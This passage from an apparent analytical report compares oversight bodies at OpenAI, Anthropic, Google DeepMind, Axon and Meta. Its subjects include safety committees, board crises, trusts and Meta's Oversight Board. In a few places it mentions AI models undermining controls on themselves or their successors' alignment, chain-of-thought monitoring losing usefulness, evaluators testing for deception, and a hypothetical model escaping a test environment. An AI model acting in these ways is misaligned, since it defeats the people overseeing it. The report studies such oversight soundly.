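Part-time directors can't sensibly make a decision in half an hour, so staff should have the power to stop a run. Decisions to restart can take longer. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold for weeks, which would have given the SSC plenty of time to examine the evidence and agree the conditions for going ahead. The company's technical report listed approval of "restoration" among the decisions that still needed a clear owner, but did not assign any of them to the committee.

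### The people who do the safety work

A safety review committee depends on employees to run tests, notice odd results and report them. Decisions about those employees can weaken its reviews without changing the committee's charter.

OpenAI's preparedness team worked on catastrophic risks from the company's models. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI had dissolved the team and given its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a computer-generated summary of press coverage. The summary mentions concerns that the change would dilute oversight while OpenAI was preparing to go public and losing several leaders.

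The available facts support more than one interpretation. Moving specialists into other teams can bring them closer to the engineers whose work they check, and the duties still exist. But a dedicated team has a leader who can complain when a test is late or too short, and duties spread over several groups are easier to neglect unnoticed. The timing was poor, since OpenAI had just learned that warnings seen by one team had failed to reach another. It is not publicly known whether the company consulted the SSC, which has no express right to approve changes in safety staffing.

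The dispute over individual employees was more bitter. In early October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had worked on it too. The three wrote to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the sudden dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

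OpenAI said it fired three safety researchers over a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and denied punishing them for being outspoken (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It set out its position in an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

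In the letter, the three denied leaking information for a press article about AI designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni maintained that they had dealt with outside organisations as their jobs required, while OpenAI was still working out its policies. Wang said that she had received access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

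Outsiders can't tell which side is right, and both the researchers and OpenAI have an interest in defending what they did. A company must be able to dismiss people who misuse confidential material, including safety researchers. But if the rules were as unsettled as claimed in the letter, other employees may now avoid legitimate contact with outside experts because they don't know what could get them fired. That would make it harder for the SSC to hear about problems, even if every dismissal was justified.

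The letter also asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models. Much of the company's monitoring relies on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working, though this does not always match what drives the model's behaviour. Korbak and colleagues argued that the written reasoning was becoming less useful for monitoring and that companies should avoid designs that would make it even less useful. If a company chose such a design early in development, a reviewer who saw the model at launch would have less evidence to examine and could not easily recover what was lost.

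The three also asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, and for OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside assessors a place inside the company. Management responded publicly to the dispute. It is not publicly known what the SSC did with the letter, or whether its members considered staff dismissals within their remit.

### Outside assessors inside the company

On 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, introduced the first agreements, a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

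Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. The team will look for models that try to undermine their successors' alignment or the controls on themselves, during training, testing and internal deployment. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and other misbehaviour.

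NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short, but praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. He thought the company might be retreating from Altman's pledge, since its announcement instead cited commitments under the White House Accord.

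Both criticisms seem fair, but even the restricted pilot covers parts of development that a test of the final model would miss. Apollo's team could in principle have seen the kind of behaviour that spread during IM1's training. A team inside the company for four months is also more likely to notice a slow change than three investigators with six days and a fixed list of questions.

The assessors investigate and report, so somebody else has to act on what they find. The SSC has considerable formal power but no known technical staff of its own. If the assessors could take urgent findings straight to the committee, it would get some of the technical help it lacks, and the findings would reach people with some power to act on them. If the findings go only to managers, the committee will still depend on those managers to pass on bad news.

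### Legal rules and internal models

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI give outsiders another way to examine a developer's procedures. OpenAI said that its Frontier Governance Framework is its public summary under the European Code, describing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks and protects the models that the EU's AI Act covers.

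OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go further than the law currently requires. This matters for a model like IM1, because OpenAI can more easily withdraw a promise about internal models if it appears only in the Preparedness Framework than if it also appears in the legal document. This division of promises does not settle how far either set of rules applies to a company's internal use of its models.

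## Bodies with a remit over the whole company

A board of directors can act even when no launch is planned. It can question a training run, a dismissal or a misleading briefing, and it can replace a chief executive who ignores it. OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 but agreed to reinstate him within five days.

### Five days in November 2023

The board then had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president, who also chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were from outside the company. Investors had no right to elect directors.

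On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors removed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. They made Mira Murati interim chief executive.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of Altman's removal only minutes before the public did. It still had leverage, because it supplied OpenAI's computing and held a licence to its technology. Other investors also had leverage. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many employees liked Altman and also stood to lose money, because his removal put that sale in doubt. Investors spent the weekend pressing for his return.

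The talks failed on Sunday night, and the board appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in removing Altman.

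According to Fortune (2026), this threat forced the board to reverse its decision. On Tuesday night, OpenAI announced an agreement to bring Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers. Microsoft soon received a non-voting seat.

OpenAI's directors could choose who ran the company, but they couldn't make anyone work for that person. They lost control of the decision because other people could leave and take most of the company's value with them, whereas in the formal models of authority, a principal loses control because she lacks information.

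Sutskever recalled in his deposition that executives had warned the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission. He recalled Toner replying that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. That position is coherent for a director of a nonprofit whose duty is to humanity rather than to a business. But by Monday, if the board had held firm, the research would probably have moved to Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no authority over it.

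### Why the directors acted

Toner gave a fuller explanation on a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. She also said he had tried to push her off the board after she published a research paper he disliked. These complaints were in addition to the inaccurate information about safety reviews. The directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out.

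OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's removal and published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm found that the previous directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without warning important stakeholders, completing an inquiry or letting Altman respond, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company.

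Fortune reports that safety concerns were part of the reason for the dismissal, which seems to contradict the review. Both could be partly right. Toner complained that she couldn't trust what Altman told the board, some of which was about safety procedures. A director can distrust what a CEO says about safety without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

Altman rejoined the board when OpenAI published the summary. He conceded that he should have handled his dispute with a former director "with more grace and care". Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) describes how former directors, testifying at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, criticised Altman's honesty and integrity. Axios reported that Musk's lawyers also questioned Altman about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he held a stake, including the chip maker Cerebras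 and the fusion company Helion. Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop powerful AI safely. His argument may help explain why so many employees and investors took his side, but it doesn't answer the directors' complaint about candour.

The trial strengthened the evidence that several senior people distrusted Altman, but it added little about whether removing him was wise. The best-supported criticism of the directors is still the law firm's, which concerns how they removed him. They could have prepared a public explanation and found a successor whom the staff respected. This might have kept some employees, but it would also have made a leak more likely, and it would not have removed Microsoft's job offers or the employees' interest in the share sale.

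### The trust that elects Anthropic's directors

Two months before the crisis at OpenAI, Anthropic announced a different way of giving people without a financial interest some power over an AI company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who hold a special class of stock, Class T, which earns no money but lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors. The body is legally a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a stated aim instead of benefiting named people. Its aim, like Anthropic's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

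Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. One of the first five was Paul Christiano, who left in 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers, explains the Trust's design. The trustees' power was to grow in stages until they could elect a majority of the board. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, the Trust elected one of five directors in 2024, with a second seat due that July and a third in November. The board later grew to seven, with four seats for the Trust.

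| Director elected by the Trust | Background | Joined | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the data company Confluent | May 2024 | Resigned in May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | Serving |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | February 2026 | Serving |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 | Serving |

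Anthropic did not say who had elected Liddell. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) inferred that the Trust had, because the stockholders' three seats were already filled.

The Trust has been slow to use its main power. It was due to gain the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024, but Anthropic announced only in April 2026, when Narasimhan joined, that the Trust's appointees had become a majority. Kreps resigned the next month. In early October, loops found his seat still empty, which left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the company's rules at that time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could usually break a tie. If the board had split evenly over pausing a training run, he could have cast the deciding vote on whether to overrule his own management.

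Seats on the Trust itself have also stayed empty. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023, and Christiano left the following April. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, another critical post, complained that the trustees had replaced neither. In October 2026, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, bringing the Trust to four of its five trustees.

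The latest vacancy arose when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who became a trustee in January 2026, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Trustees own no Anthropic stock, but a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a financial interest in pleasing its managers and so may be less independent. There is no evidence that this affected Cuéllar's decisions. A simple rule requiring a gap between the two posts would address the concern.

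### What the trustees are told and asked

Anthropic said at the outset that it expected the trustees to deal with extreme events and long-range issues, not day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. For example, they could make sure that the company's leaders had an incentive to test models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

The Trust must receive notice of certain major actions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Advance notice gives the trustees time to speak to the directors they elected, but no veto of their own.

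The trustees also have a role in safety policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company handles severe risks from its models. Under the version adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and a senior safety officer decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, and the board consulted the Trust before approving changes to the policy. More recent arrangements provide for regular safety briefings. The trustees can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

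That last power is useful because part-time trustees can't check a long technical report themselves, and a company that picks its own reviewers can pick lenient ones. But these rights cover only information and advice. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that Anthropic's IPO filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. If they object to a release, they have to persuade the managers or directors, or choose different directors.

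The Trust has not yet had a public conflict with Anthropic's management. In February 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the company to drop its restrictions on military uses of Claude or lose a $200 million contract, and Amodei refused. Any part the trustees had in that decision is not public. The right to elect directors protects a company's mission against its own investors and managers but is of little use against a government.

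### Whether stockholders can overrule the trustees

The main criticism of the Trust is that it may hold its powers only as long as stockholders allow. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that large enough majorities of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the terms or shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If Amazon and Google, two of the largest investors, could abolish the Trust after one appointment they disliked, the trustees would have good reason never to make such an appointment.

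Anthropic had already called the Trust an experiment and wanted a way to repair it if the design turned out to be bad. The majorities required to change it would rise as the Trust gained power. Longterm Wiki's machine-written summary of an earlier version of the company's certificate of incorporation describes two routes for changes from November 2025, both of which would have been hard for an angry investor to use. One required 85 per cent of the voting power, and the other included a threshold of 75 per cent of the voting common stock held by the founders.

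In loops's reading, nothing in the certificate in force in October 2026 allowed other stockholders to override the Trust, and converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent. Any means of abolishing the Trust would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement, also private, might restrict whom the trustees could appoint.

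*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. The new share structure weakens the original criticism and raises another. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. A single share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and on the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that public shareholders cannot hold more than 49.9 per cent of the votes, however many shares they buy. The shares held by strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, carry almost no votes.

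Outside investors therefore have little chance of outvoting everyone else and abolishing the Trust. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders receive a class of stock with votes on limited matters. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, are founders, directors and its most senior managers, so on this reading the people who can overrule the Trust include those it is supposed to supervise.

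The need for employees' agreement is a real obstacle for founders who want to weaken the Trust for commercial reasons, since many people joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety. It would probably be a weaker obstacle if the dispute were over the chief executive's job. At OpenAI, more than nine in ten employees sided with the chief executive against the directors, although the staff there also included many people worried about AI risk.

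Even a trust that nobody can abolish has to interpret a vague mission. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought Anthropic had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said the mission would still matter in a takeover bid, citing Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Musk's very high offer in 2022 even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh considerations besides price, and those elected by the Trust could do so without worrying that disappointed investors would vote them out.

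### Dismissal and appointment

OpenAI's old board and Anthropic's Trust both derive their influence from the power to choose who runs the company. The old board could dismiss the chief executive directly, while the trustees have to work through directors. This makes the Trust weaker in an emergency. If a model broke out of a test environment over a weekend, a board election would take too long.

The indirect power to appoint directors may be easier to use in ordinary times. When the Trust appointed Hastings and Narasimhan to the board, no supplier threatened to withdraw and no employee had a reason to sign a letter. Such directors can ask for test results, question a launch date or set a chief executive's priorities for years without a public dispute. A manager who knows the trustees will fill the next vacancy also has a reason to keep their confidence. OpenAI's nonprofit has a similar right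 to appoint the for-profit company's directors, but the overlap between the two boards makes that right harder to use independently.

Dismissing a popular chief executive is so disruptive that directors will tolerate a lot before they try it. Managers can work this out, so the power to dismiss may do little to restrain smaller faults. A chief executive who gives the board one misleading answer about a safety review can be fairly sure that the directors won't risk the company over it. OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive from the start, but few established ways to take lesser action. They might have achieved more with less dramatic measures, such as insisting that the heads of the safety teams report to them directly.

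Fortune compared OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, which kept an independent board after Unilever bought it. Some US states, angered by that board's political decisions, sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in Unilever. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told the magazine that these directors could do what they liked, however much it cost Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them. OpenAI's directors were in much the same legal position, but three of the four who voted to remove Altman left the board in less than a week.

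Outsiders can see influence through appointments no better than they can see the SSC's confidential work. The directors' backgrounds provide a little evidence. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have run large organisations or their finances, and none specialises in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That is a fair description, although experience of standing up to executives is also useful on a board, and Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry.

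A board majority appointed by the Trust could also end up dismissing Amodei, and his staff could then leave, as OpenAI's threatened to. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock in the offering and that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to finance some of its payments, bought about $1 billion. Google's shares carry almost no votes, and Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023, but a supplier with money at stake can still put pressure on a board by offering the staff jobs or changing the terms on which it provides computing.

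### Advice on a wide range of subjects

Some companies have given outside experts a broad remit but no decision-making power. Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and advise the company on difficult questions about AI, such as facial recognition and fairness. They could not block a product or require Google to answer them.

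A dispute over its membership ended the council. Google had appointed Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, declined to serve. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

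An advisory body depends on respect because the company has no obligation to listen to it. Respect is harder to win when the subject is broad. People may agree on who can judge a test of hacking ability, but they disagree about who should speak for society on AI ethics as a whole. Google could have consulted its staff before choosing its council's members, but it would still have had to decide whether a council meant to reflect public opinion should include views that many employees found offensive.

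Axon's ethics board lasted longer and had more success. In 2019 the board recommended against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed, although the board had no power to compel it. Axon gave up little by following the advice, because the board considered the technology too unreliable and the company had not built a business around it.

The later dispute concerned drones armed with Tasers. The board had spent more than a year considering a limited trial by police, and in May 2022 a majority advised Axon not to go ahead. Later that month, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, responded on 2 June with a plan to put the drones in schools, a much wider use than the police trial the board had just advised against. Most of the board's members resigned over the plan.

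Smith paused the project as the resignations became public, so the members did influence the outcome, but they gave up their seats to do it. A committee with the power to refuse could have rejected the school drones and stayed on to review the next product, whereas Axon's advisers could influence the decision only by resigning. Anyone who later wanted to revive the drones would face different advisers, or none.

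### DeepMind's search for independence

When Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained a promise of an ethics board for its technology. They wanted to secure independent oversight before Google had a reason to resist it. Google never published a list of the board's members or an account of its work, so the board's powers are unclear.

The founders then sought a firmer arrangement. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had negotiated with Google for years over a separate legal structure, with features of a nonprofit, so that no single company would control the most powerful AI. Google called off the talks that spring. DeepMind depended on its owner for money and computing, and an owner that pays for research can understandably object to giving up control over the results. In 2019 Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off about £1.1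 billion of DeepMind's debt.

DeepMind's founders probably had the most bargaining power in 2014, when they could still have refused to sell to Google. They left the details of oversight until after the sale, when they could only ask or threaten to leave. Anthropic wrote an early version of its Trust into the documents for its first large investment round in 2021, and later investors knew about it when they bought shares.

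Google DeepMind, formed in 2023 when Google merged DeepMind with another of its research groups, now relies on internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether a project should go ahead and under what safety conditions. Its remit covers further development as well as deployment, so it could in principle have raised the problems with Larch, the hypothetical model, in March. The AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, works with the Responsibility and Safety Council on extreme risks from future systems. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the counterpart of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, these councils also help approve the company's response when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability.

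The councils have access to the technology and to the people building it, which Google's outside advisers lacked. However, their members work for Google, and the company does not publish their recommendations or say how often managers have declined them. A member who loses an argument over a training run can appeal to a more senior executive, but not to anyone with a duty to put the public's interest ahead of Google's.

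## Meta's Oversight Board: what its binding rulings reach

Google DeepMind's councils answer to Google's managers. Meta has gone further by agreeing to obey a group of outsiders, but only on what happens to particular posts. The company, then called Facebook, announced its Oversight Board in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and severe criticism of its handling of hate speech in Myanmar. The board chose its first cases in October 2020. It has a much fuller public record than OpenAI's SSC because it publishes its rulings and reasons, while the SSC keeps its proceedings confidential.

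### How a case arrives

Suppose Instagram removes a user's photograph of a protest because a reviewer thinks it glorifies violence. Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), the user must first appeal to Meta. If Meta stands by the removal and the board is allowed to examine this type of post, she gets a reference number and has 15 days to take the case to the board. She can explain in writing why she posted the photograph and why she thinks Meta was wrong. Someone who reports a post can also appeal if Meta leaves it up.

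Meta can also refer cases that it considers significant and difficult, and the board is free to turn them down.

The board's staff sort the appeals using criteria set by a committee of members. The committee then picks cases by majority vote, normally within 90 days, and the full board can override the committee. Meta has no vote, but it can declare a case ineligible on legal grounds, for example if the post is illegal somewhere and restoring it could expose the company to prosecution or government sanctions.

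A panel of five members takes the case. Staff assign them at random where possible, and at least one comes from the region the post mainly affects. Meta supplies the post, its history and the reasons for its decision. The panel can ask for more, but Meta may refuse if it decides the information is unnecessary, technically hard to provide or legally sensitive. If the panel cannot agree, a majority decides. The whole board then sees the draft decision and may send the case to a new panel.

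The board aims to publish a ruling within 90 days of announcing a case. Urgent cases take at most 30 days, but the board can use this faster procedure only if Meta requests it or consents. Apart from that restriction, the way cases start is the strongest part of the board's scope, since any eligible user can bring a case and the members choose which ones to hear.

### What Meta must do after a ruling

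The Oversight Board's charter (2023) lets it order Meta to restore or remove a post, and uphold or reverse a classification, such as a finding that an image is graphic and needs a warning screen. The board has "no authority or powers beyond those expressly defined by this charter". Members judge each case by Meta's own content policies and values, paying particular attention to human rights norms on free expression.

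Meta must carry out an Oversight Board ruling within seven days unless doing so could break the law. For example, if the board orders Meta to restore a protest photograph, Meta's lawyers first check whether any country's law requires the company to block it there.

Thousands of other people may have posted the same photograph. Meta has to look for identical posts with "parallel context", meaning roughly that people used the picture in the same way. But Meta decides whether it has the technical and operational capacity to apply the ruling to them. Facebook's *Responding to the Oversight Board’s First Decisions* (2021) mentions that the company's systems can't always identify a copy that differs slightly, so a cropped version of the photograph might stay down. The ruling would not cover a copy with a caption praising the violence, because its context is different.

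When Meta's software can match copies of an image, one decision can affect many posts. Meta keeps banks of images that reviewers have found to break its rules, and the software automatically removes new copies. In 2022 the board ruled on a cartoon of police violence in Colombia that reviewers had wrongly added to a bank. After such a mistake, the software removes the image each time somebody posts it. Meta later set up a team to manage the banks and a tool to detect sudden rises in wrongful matches.

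A post that raises the same question but isn't identical falls outside the ruling. The board can address it only by attaching a policy recommendation to the ruling. Meta must consider the recommendation in its policy process and reply publicly within 60 days, but may decline to follow it. Meta can also ask for a policy advisory opinion, which is nonbinding general guidance that need not concern a particular post.

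During the Iranian protests of 2022, protesters used the slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which can mean either "death to" or "down with" Iran's Supreme Leader. The Oversight Board could order Meta to restore the post in the case before it, but protecting other people who used the slogan required a change in how Meta applied its rule on threats. Meta agreed to allow the slogan while the protests continued. According to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the board's report on its first five years, Instagram posts containing the slogan then rose by 29 per cent across the accounts, pages and groups compared.

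### Who pays and who appoints

Meta funds the board through a trust created in October 2019, and a company owned by the trust pays the members and staff. Meta cannot take back money it has already given. In 2024 it confirmed another $30 million, enough to fund the board through 2027.

Meta chose the first co-chairs, then worked with them to choose the other original members. Now a committee of members proposes candidates, the full board votes on them, and the trustees appoint or reject those who win a majority. Members serve three-year terms, for up to nine years. The board had 21 members in December 2025.

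Meta still selects the trustees, who include three to six individuals and a corporate trustee that helps with administration. The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* lists a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School among them, so Meta has not filled the posts with its own managers. Trustees may not interfere in cases. They can dismiss a board member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a ruling.

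These rules protect members well against punishment for any single decision, but they protect the board as an institution less, because Meta decides whether to provide more money after 2027. Members who want the board to survive have some reason to avoid demands that would make Meta regret creating it. There is no evidence that this incentive has changed a ruling, though such an effect would be hard to detect.

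Meta also has considerable influence over the bylaws. It needs the agreement of two thirds of the board's members to remove an authority it has given the board under the article on Meta's own commitments. But the list of posts that users may appeal is in a different article, which Meta can amend without the members' consent, as long as it consults the board and the trustees agree.

### Appeals and rulings

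The board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than the year before, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Meta referred only eight of them. The board issued 65 decisions that year, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. The ratio is approximate because some of the cases would have arrived in 2023 and a decision can cover several posts.

Thirty-one of the 65 were summary decisions, which are short rulings on cases where Meta has already admitted its mistake and reversed itself. The board probably deserves some credit for these corrections, since the appeal may have prompted Meta to look again. But it had to settle an unresolved disagreement with Meta in at most 34 decisions, or about one for every 16,400 appeals.

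The annual report gives no total for decisions that overturned Meta. That total would be a poor guide to how often Meta makes mistakes, because the committee looks for difficult and important cases. *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, an essay for the board's fifth anniversary, reports that the board published more than 200 decisions in those five years.

A small number of rulings isn't necessarily a failure, since a supreme court also refuses most cases and picks those that will guide later decisions. But a user who loses an appeal to Meta has almost no chance that the board will take up her case.

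### Recommendations, and who counts them as carried out

The board had made 317 recommendations by August 2025. The table uses the board's own classification but combines the two kinds of refusal.

| Status on 18 August 2025 | Number | Share of 317 | Change since the previous annual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented, with published evidence | 60 | 19% | +15 |
| Partly implemented, with published evidence | 47 | 15% | +17 |
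| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% | +8 |
| Meta reports that it has done this or already did it, without published evidence | 47 | 15% | +5 |
| Declined | 46 | 15% | -1 |
| Omitted or reframed by Meta | 26 | 8% | +10 |

The categories add up to 315, and the report does not explain the other two. The share that Meta has implemented, is working on or says it already does is 74 per cent in the report's summary and 77 per cent in the table.

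Four months later, the board's five-year report stated that Meta had "implemented 75%" of its recommendations. Social Media Today, a trade publication, repeated the figure as evidence of the board's value. The figure is much too high judging by the August numbers, which counted 107 recommendations, or 34 per cent, with published evidence of full or partial implementation. The rest of the 75 per cent is mostly unfinished work and unproven statements by Meta. The 34 per cent may slightly understate Meta's progress, since some recommendations were recent, others take years, and the number with published evidence had risen from 75 recommendations to 107 since the previous report.

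The board's data team assigns each recommendation to a category and asks Meta for proof. Meta keeps a separate record. Meta had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner (2026) in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. In the report's appendix, Meta gave updates on 89 entries, some of which combine similar recommendations. It marked 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long term, and said it would give no further updates on the other two.

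Meta seems to mark a board recommendation "complete" when it has stopped working on it, whether or not it has met the board's test. For example, Meta had closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow how posts spread, and offered the Meta Content Library instead. The board asked Meta to admit CrowdTangle's former users to the new library within three weeks of their applying, and to provide a list of those users and how long each had waited as proof. Meta refused to share the list on privacy grounds, described improvements to its application process and marked the recommendation complete. It also labelled its commitment "implementing in part".

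It can also be hard to tell what caused a change. After Facebook suspended Donald Trump in 2021, the board asked for figures on restricted accounts, broken down by region and country. Meta marked the request as complete because it now publishes such data for EU member states in its reports under the Digital Services Act. The board had asked for worldwide figures, and the EU law probably influenced what Meta published more than the board's request did.

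There seems to be no independent audit of either record. The board's team has measured some effects itself, using Meta's data. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", to people it classed as dangerous. After Meta relaxed this rule on the board's advice, the team found that, among posts viewed over 50,000 times, the daily number containing the word rose by 19.5 per cent. It is plausible that the change increased such posts, but the team compared two periods without a control group, and Meta 
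also loosened its speech rules more generally in January 2025, during the later period.

### Special treatment for prominent accounts

Meta's cross-check programme gives extra review to posts by influential users before the company removes them. A whistleblower revealed it in 2021. Meta then asked the board for a policy advisory opinion. The board needed that request because it can't open a general inquiry into Meta's procedures by itself.

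The board found that a prominent user's post could stay up for days awaiting extra review after a reviewer had judged that it broke the rules, and backlogs could extend the wait to weeks or months. Posts spread fastest during this period, so the delay could do the most harm in serious cases such as revenge pornography. Meta admitted that "a lack of governance" had let some users escape enforcement.

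The opinion contained 32 recommendations, none of them binding. Meta changed how it compiled and audited the list of protected users. By its own figures, the time to resolve 90 per cent of cross-check reviews fell by 96 per cent between late 2022 and early 2023, a large improvement in a programme that served some of the company's most valuable users.

The programme's limits became a public issue again in October 2026. Meta removed an Instagram account of the US protest movement No Kings shortly before the midterm elections. It also restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during the country's election. Combs (2026) reported in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical glitches. The Oversight Board's co-chairs (2026) said it was unclear why cross-check had not covered the No Kings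 accounts.

The co-chairs responded with a statement, which is not binding on Meta. They also repeated the board's request, first made after Brazil's 2022 election, for public measures of how well Meta protects elections. In June 2025, Meta confirmed that it had adopted an eight-part framework, which the board welcomed while noting that it hadn't yet seen the framework in use. More than a year later, the co-chairs wrote that Meta still published activity totals, such as the number of accounts removed, but nothing that showed whether its work was effective. Evidently, a recommendation can count as implemented without achieving its main purpose.

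### The changes of January 2025

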